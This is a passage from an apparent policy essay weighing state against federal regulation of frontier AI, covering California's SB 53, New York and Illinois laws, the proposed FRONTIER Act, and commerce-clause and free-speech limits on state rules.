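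The objection about a few states governing the nation is stronger. A developer can't realistically train a separate model for California, so California's choices affect users in Texas who have no vote there. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called this precedent the "biggest danger" of SB 53, though he conceded that the law had some thoughtful provisions (quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI*, 2025). A disclosure law mostly gives Texans access to the same reports, but a California limit on automated AI research could delay the models they use.

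National security is a good reason for the federal government to handle some of this work, since federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programs that no state emergency office can match. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes mandatory federal testing of the most capable models, a framework similar to Illinois's SB 315, and preemption of state laws on the same risks. But the national security argument supports giving this work to a capable federal regulator, and none exists yet.

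### The case for state laws

The federal center that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If Congress preempted the state laws now, nothing binding would replace them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the FRONTIER Act but wants Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

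Supporters also value the chance to compare approaches. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". From 2028, Illinois will require audits and New York won't, so researchers could check whether audits reveal problems that don't appear in published reports. The comparison will be imperfect, because the same companies operate in both states and an Illinois audit may change how they behave everywhere. Researchers could still learn what auditors find and how much audits cost.

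A three-year freeze would prevent states from acting on what they learned. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his point, since it exposed a gap in SB 53 less than seven months after the law took effect.

Using the same wording across states answers part of the patchwork objection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* urged "aligning standards across jurisdictions" in 2025 (Jackson 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). New York and Illinois later copied most of California's text. But copying also spreads mistakes, and three legislatures now have to fix the injury requirement for stolen weights.

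### Constitutional limits

The Constitution restricts state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or that burden interstate commerce far more than they benefit the state. A law isn't invalid just because it has effects outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside California.

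SB 53 should survive such a challenge. It treats Californian and outside developers alike, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. Much of the conduct it regulates also happens in California, which had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in 2025, according to the governor. A cap on automated research would be easier to challenge in court, especially if California applied it to a laboratory in another state.

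Free speech is a less certain issue. States can generally require companies to publish plain facts about their products, but courts are stricter about laws that make companies express opinions on disputed subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its view of "catastrophic risk" is also an opinion. The state could answer that test results about weapons are much closer to a safety warning on a chemical. That is a good answer for test results, but a weaker one for a framework that makes a company explain which risks it considers acceptable.

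A court that treated a model's answers as protected speech might view a shutdown order as censorship in advance, which the First Amendment rarely allows. An order limited to an agent that was breaking into computers would be easier to defend than one that closed a chatbot with 100 million users.

### What would decide between state and federal law

Companies could strengthen the case for preemption by identifying two frontier duties that they can't meet at the same time, or by publishing what it costs them to comply in three states. This would be difficult now because the duties overlap so much, but it would become easier if California and New York adopted different testing standards. A company might then have to test the same model twice, and a release that one state allowed could be illegal in the other.

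The case for state laws would weaken if Congress passed a law at least as strong and funded an agency able to enforce it. States could still share in enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties, so a state that gave up writing its own rules could still act if federal officials didn't.

A federal floor would preserve more state authority, but someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose Congress required developers to report every break-in within 10 days, and a state required them to report only break-ins that injured someone, but within two days. The state law would be faster but narrower. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they would have to choose one. If they compared each provision separately, developers would have to follow both laws and would still face much of the patchwork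 they want Congress to remove.
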